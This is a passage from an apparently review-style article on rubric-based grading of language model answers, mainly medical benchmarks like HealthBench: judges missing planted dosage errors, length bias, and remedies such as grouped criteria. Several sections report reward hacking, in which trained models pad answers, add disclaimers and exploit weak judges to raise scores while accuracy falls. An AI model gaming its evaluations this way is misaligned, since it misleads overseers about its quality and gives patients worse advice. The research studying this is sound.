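| Over-triage | 72 | 46.6 | 41.8 | 47 |
| Omission | 94 | 33.6 | 55.8 | 35 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78 | 31.3 | 56.0 | 41 |
| Overgeneralization | 67 | 20.3 | 69.7 | 64 |
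| Dosage error | 100 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 72 |
| Additional diagnosis | 72 | 19.0 | 66.8 | 80 |
| Evidence fabrication | 50 | 18.8 | 65.6 | 95 |
| Overconfidence | 67 | 17.8 | 72.6 | 79 |
| Threshold error | 100 | 15.8 | 71.9 | 88 |

The original answer won most pairs for only three types of error: under-triage, treatment errors and missed contraindications. Every review of a dosage or threshold error said it could change care, yet about 70% of those pairs tied. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no visible difference to the score.

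Physicians who write a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but they can't list every cut-off a model might get wrong or every study it might invent. Added errors are especially hard to cover because most criteria reward the presence of something. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria do this, while 22.5% reward the absence of something.

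Coverage can't be the only limit, although Farrow and colleagues conclude that it is the main one. Nearly two thirds of the answers with an omission had a relevant criterion, but the original scored higher in only about a third of the omission pairs. Relevant criteria tested one at a time had an AUROC of only 0.609 across all error types. A criterion can concern the right drug without specifying the dose, so a wrong dose may not affect the verdict.

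Criteria that bundle several facts can also hide errors. "Gives Europa's diameter or its orbital period correctly" is still met if the answer gets one of the two wrong. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria and regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected HealthBench Professional conversations changed by up to 15.9 points, and splitting "and" criteria moved scores in the opposite direction from splitting "or" criteria. The ranking of the six models they tested didn't change.

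Another possibility is that the judge's verdict depends too little on what the criterion requires. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing HealthBench criteria without changing the answers, so a correct verdict should also have reversed. The judge's verdict reversed for only 16.8% of a Gemma model's answers and 32.2% of a Llama model's.

### How far the planted errors can be trusted

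Planted errors show what a rubric misses, but not how often models make such errors. A model that gets a dose wrong may also omit the accompanying warning, and a criterion could catch that omission. Farrow and colleagues designed their study to exclude such clues to an error.

The original answers, which scored about 0.61 on HealthBench, were not verified. If an original already failed the relevant criterion, a planted error couldn't lower its score on that criterion. Some unchanged scores may therefore come from weak originals rather than from gaps in the rubric.

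Planted errors that would not change a patient's care explain little of the result. Leaving out the four error types that reviewers disagreed about most (evidence fabrication, overconfidence, additional diagnosis and over-triage) raises the AUROC over all HealthBench pairs from 0.59 to only about 0.62.

Missing unforeseen errors can distort how these benchmarks rank models, which is arguably their main purpose. If all models made such errors equally often, missing them would make every model look better without changing the order, but models' factual error rates differ. A high rubric score doesn't guarantee a low error rate, as o3's results on PanCanBench showed.

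### When the criteria supply the facts

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues used 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a medical collection. They compared three kinds of rubric: 12 general criteria for all questions, criteria from a model called OpenRubrics that reflect the question but state broad principles, and about 29 criteria per question from the RubricHub method, which name specific facts. These are the AUROC values with three judges:

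| Rubric | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General criteria | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

With general criteria, GPT-4.1 did far better than Qwen, presumably because it had more medical knowledge. With RubricHub's criteria, the gap almost disappeared, because those criteria contained the facts. But tailoring a rubric to the question isn't enough, since GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the general criteria, some of which directly covered factual accuracy.

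RubricHub also had an unusual advantage here, because the models that wrote its criteria saw most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. On the hardest pairs, a small model that only checked whether this text supported each answer did almost as well as the rubrics.

The researchers then removed every criterion that could be checked in a reference book, which was 79% of them. On the hardest pairs, GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Deleting four fifths of any rubric would cause some of that drop, so a fairer test would also have deleted the same number of criteria at random for comparison. Individual fact-checking criteria separated the two answers 18.5% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the other criteria. The rubrics' advantage may therefore come partly from the large number of facts they check.

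### Two attempts to catch the missed errors

Farrow and colleagues first tried turning the 13 error types into criteria, each with a penalty of 7 points. GPT-4.1 marked the right criterion "met" for 90.6% of fabricated evidence errors, 86.4% of over-triage errors and 61.8% of treatment errors, but for only 30.8% of dosage errors, 16.7% of threshold errors and 2.2% of omissions. The method looks precise because most of the criteria rarely applied to the original answers.

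The result for fabricated evidence was misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 40 answers with real, verified ones, GPT-4.1 still labeled the evidence fabricated in 37 of the answers, including 29 of the 30 with studies published after 2024. In one case, its stated reason was that a study from 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. The judge apparently reacted to the citation of a study, whether or not the study existed. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) also found that judges penalized true facts in long research reports as fabricated.

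The researchers next ran a simplified version of SAFE, which checks an answer's claims by searching the web, on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied under the rubric. They excluded errors that only remove text. The system extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found no support for it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubrics had missed.

The system also flagged original text as unsupported in 55.3% of the pairs, a figure the paper describes in two ways. According to the main text, it covers claims from the original answers. With about 32 claims per answer, false alarms on only 2% or 3% of claims could produce it. According to an appendix, it covers only the original version of the claim that the error changed. In that case, the system rejected more than half of these original claims, and a flag would be weak evidence of an error. Nobody verified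 the originals, so some of the flags may have been correct.

### Other tests with damaged answers

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea before most of today's rubric benchmarks existed. Its test set, FBI, has 1,884 answers with planted errors in 22 categories, such as wrong numbers, events out of order and ignored instructions. Another 516 answers have harmless changes, mostly rewording, that shouldn't affect the score.

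A general grading rubric made GPT-4 Turbo's scores less sensitive to factual errors, but also steadier when changes were harmless. The model gave the same score after 73% of the factual errors with the rubric, compared with 54% without it. It changed its score after 4% of the harmless changes with the rubric, compared with 29% without it. The rubric had only three levels, which left little room for a small drop in score, and adding two more levels helped slightly.

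When the judge could see the undamaged answer as a reference, it gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors, but it also withheld full marks from 37% of the versions with harmless changes. That result is for a 2024 model, but it shows why a test of this kind needs harmless changes too, because without them a judge that lowers its score after any change looks perfect.

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) damaged a growing share of each answer's sentences instead of inserting one error. On HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general requests, they reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences or added irrelevant ones. Reversing meanings lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. When they added irrelevant sentences, they often had to alter over 35% of the sentences before the score fell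 by 25%.

The sharp change in scores when sentences are reversed is compatible with the many ties Farrow and colleagues found. Reversing much of an answer almost certainly affects something a criterion checks, but a single wrong dose may not. A benchmark can therefore pass the test in *RubricRobustness* and still miss most isolated errors.

Newer judges can miss serious errors too. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, graded copies of one project with a different error in each. The unaltered project got 95%. Only a script that generated random numbers and presented them as real earthquake data lowered the average mark substantially. Neither a headline that misreported the main finding nor a test script that tested nothing had a comparable effect. The experiment used a single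 project, so it can't show how often judges miss such errors.

Sometimes a judge notices an error but doesn't lower the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues found cases where the judge's explanation mentioned the planted error but the score stayed the same. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a model that audited research papers flagged one kind of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but its scores didn't fall as far as the rubric required. The paper suggests that models should only list the faults they find, and a program should calculate the verdict from that list.

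## Longer answers and models trained on rubric scores

When criteria give points for including something, a longer answer has more chances to earn them. Suppose the question about Jupiter's moons had no word limit. Answer A, which leaves out one figure and gets another wrong, could include several paragraphs about each moon. Those paragraphs might supply the missing figure, and the answer key wouldn't deduct anything for the rest.

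Most rubrics mainly reward what an answer includes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a language model sorted 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a collection of model-written rubrics, by what a judge has to check. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward presence, though less heavily. The imbalance is understandable, because listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be padded or misleading.

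*MDIA* (2026), a report on a medical question-answering system, gives scores by length for 525 answers to HealthBench Professional. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The shortest answers left out content that the criteria required, which is a fair reason for a low score. Above 5,000 characters, the benchmark's length penalty outweighed any gain from the extra text.

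### Length and scores on exam questions

A longer answer may score higher because it is better, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove that judges favour length. Lin (2026) examined this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which are cheaper than their companies' best models, answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded all six sets of answers, a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers three times each, producing 3,456 grades.

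Lin's main claim is that a judge with a rubric needs little intelligence. More reasoning effort raised the score of GPT-5.6 Luna's own answers from 0.79 to 0.93 of full marks, but it hardly changed the marks that either model gave as a judge. Stronger models from the same companies also gave nearly the same marks. The judges seem to have needed the answer key more than the criteria. When Lin removed the criteria from 12 of the questions but kept any official answer, agreement between judges barely changed (an ICC of 0.888, compared with 0.880). Removing the official answers as well lowered the ICC to 0.628 and inflated the scores.

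No person graded the answers, so the study can't show whether a teacher would give the same marks. It also doesn't show how weak a judge can be before the grading suffers.

Within a typical question, longer answers scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. Yet Claude's answers averaged about 520 characters and GPT's about 230, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. A constructed example with the moon question shows how both can be true:

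| Answer | Characters | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|
| Terse writer, diameters only | 120 | 0.50 |
| Wordy writer, diameters only | 250 | 0.50 |
| Terse writer, all eight figures | 300 | 1.00 |
| Wordy writer, all eight figures | 600 | 1.00 |

The rank correlation between length and recall is 0.89, but both writers average 0.75 recall even though one writes twice as much. Each writer needs more space to give more figures, while the wordy style adds nothing that counts toward recall. Lin explains the exam results the same way.

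This is only weak evidence that the judges had no length bias. Two models provide only one comparison between a long style and a short one. The averages would also be equal if Claude's answers were slightly worse and the judges gave them a little extra for length. The difference in length may also come mostly from the essays, on which all six set-ups scored within 0.04 of one another. Grading the same answers with and without padding would be a more direct test.

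The results also provide little evidence about much longer answers. Even 520 Chinese characters are only a few hundred English words, and the exam rubrics had at most four criteria. Once an answer covers those, it can't gain more points. An answer of 10,000 characters has far more chances to gain points under a medical rubric with 30 criteria.

### Adjusting for length

An evaluator can correct the score for length. Zhao and colleagues choose a reference length, then lower the scores of longer answers and raise those of shorter ones. An answer with a safety-critical error stays at 0, however short it is. The drawback is that a long answer in which every sentence is useful loses as much as a padded one of the same length.

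*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) avoids this problem on questions that call for a brief reply. It compares the answer's length, L, with the length of a minimal sufficient answer, B:

excess length = max(0, L − B)

If 300 characters are enough to answer the moon question, a 900-character answer has an excess of 600 characters. An answer too short to be complete has an excess of 0, so the excess is useful only alongside a score for content.

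### Training a model to raise its rubric score

The tendency towards longer answers is stronger when models are trained on the rubric score. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and a judge scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above average. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

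In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, 19,800 science questions, using RubricHub's criteria. They did each run twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

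With the weak judge, much of the improvement was false. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Cheap judges may be good enough for exam answers with a key, as Lin found, but a model in training can learn to exploit a weak judge's mistakes.

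Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion, only implied the required content, or made a related statement instead of the required one. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for absent content "vacuous credit" and reports better results on medical tasks after adding explicit checks for the required content.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. The panel also compared answers from the original model with those from the medical model trained with the strong judge. On the 432 questions without ties, the panel preferred the trained model's answer 86% of the time when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer 82% of the time. These are the average ratings without a rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7:

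| Quality | Test questions: before | After | HealthBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the test questions, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

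Part of the fall in factual correctness may come from the rating scale. It gives 7 for no errors, 5 for one or two, and 1 for five or more, so a much longer answer gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is wrong. During training, answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met.

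The effects were milder on HealthBench, seemingly because its questions led the model to pad its answers less. Answers there grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. The researchers suggest instead that the effects were milder because HealthBench's criteria are more balanced, but that can't explain the ratings in the table, which used no criteria. The model had also trained on RubricHub's criteria in both cases.

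### When adding up the criteria is the problem

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria is largely at fault. The study reports two scores from HealthBench. Coverage is based on the criteria specific to each conversation, and appropriateness is based on the general criteria that physicians agreed on, which were not used in training. These general criteria test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by clearly stating an emergency referral.

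After a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was trained on summed criteria, its coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers became about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text.

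The size of the drop depends on the judge. These scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians slightly less than they agree with one another (macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65). With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the smaller model's drop was only 8 points instead of 28.

The researchers found the incentive behind the drop before any training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescoring them. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When every criterion earns points separately, a model can make up for missing the hardest and most important one by meeting easy ones.

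Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. The researchers conclude that length isn't the cause. However, the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, so the test didn't cover answers of the original length. Among the 4-billion-parameter versions whose lengths the study reports, those with answers under 5,000 characters scored 42 to 54 on appropriateness, and those with longer answers scored 25 to 43. But most of the versions with short answers had also changed little from the original model, so their higher scores may not be due to length.

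The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate ones, and deducted points for needless tests. The appropriateness score was 25.3, no better than before. The model could still earn the easy points separately.

### Grouping the criteria

The study's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a protocol. For a medical emergency, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that fails it, such as delaying urgent care. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

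reward = total weight of the groups fully met / total weight of all groups

Grouping uses all-met scoring within each group and a weighted mean across groups. Suppose a group has one hard criterion that the model meets 10% of the time and two easy ones that it meets 90% of the time, all independent and equally weighted. Under a plain sum, meeting any one of them adds a third of the group's weight. With grouping, meeting the hard one adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the group's weight on average, while meeting an easy one adds only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Training therefore rewards improvement on the hard criterion more.

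In medicine, ProRubric raised the smaller model's appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and its coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave an appropriateness of 34.9. All three appropriateness scores were far below the untrained model's 54.1.

For a comparison across subjects, DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied four general criteria to 200 questions in each. They covered answering the main request first, fitting the user's situation, avoiding padding, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model, in points out of 100:

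| Subject | Untrained score | Summed criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the original wording worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, grouping recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Many science criteria require a derivation, so just naming a topic earns no credit, but the model still raised its score by adding correct, unrequested material.

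It is debatable whether that made the science answers worse, because the two judges disagreed. In 300 comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answers of the model trained on summed criteria 262 times and the untrained model's 3 times. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's answers 151 times and the trained model's 15 times. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighed those qualities differently.

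Other changes worked nearly as well as grouping. Having the judge read the whole medical rubric and give one overall mark led to an appropriateness of 36.7. Keeping the summed score but adding a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user led to 34.2. That criterion closely resembles the test used to measure success, so its benefit may be overstated, but it is simple to add to a rubric that otherwise rewards only what an answer includes.

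### Where rubric training has worked

The same RubricHub rubrics did no such harm when used to select training examples. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained to imitate answers that had each scored highest out of six reached an appropriateness of 66.3, well above the untrained model. But its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 41.1% to 36.0%.

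Reinforcement learning on rubric scores can also bring real gains. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions, using rubrics that language models wrote from reference answers. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because padding can't earn points on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o-mini provided both the training scores and the final HealthBench scores, so the HealthBench gain may partly reflect that judge's mistakes.

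In Gunjal and colleagues' best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark, which also worked well in the later medical tests. In a separate experiment, the HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the criteria about faults. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which faults matter. Inconsistent wording could also be a reason. These criteria are supposed to describe good behaviour, but one published example describes the fault itself.

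*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger medical model that avoided another common problem, a loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The team trained separate specialist models, using reference answers for exam questions and diagnoses and rubrics only for consultations, then combined them into one model. Without extended reasoning, its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 23.0 to 41.9, and its accuracy didn't fall on any of four multiple-choice tests. ConRub-Med, an earlier model cited in the report, improved from 9.5 to 33.2 on HealthBench Hard, but its accuracy on one multiple-choice test fell from 22.4% to 17.6%. KMed's training had several stages, so its results can't be attributed to the rubrics alone.

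Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model to follow instructions using prompts that each had about seven expert-written criteria. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the answers became 33% shorter. The gain may be slightly overstated because they used the same questions to choose the best version of the model and to measure its score.

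These cases seem to differ mainly in how unnecessary text affects the score. It can break an instruction, and it can't help with a multiple-choice question, but it can earn points on a long medical rubric. How researchers measure success also matters, because HealthBench scores rose both in the studies that report better models and in those that found worse answers. A higher HealthBench score therefore can't show whether the answers improved. Researchers can check this with a test that differs from the training rubric, such as multiple-choice questions for knowledge or the physicians' general criteria for advice.
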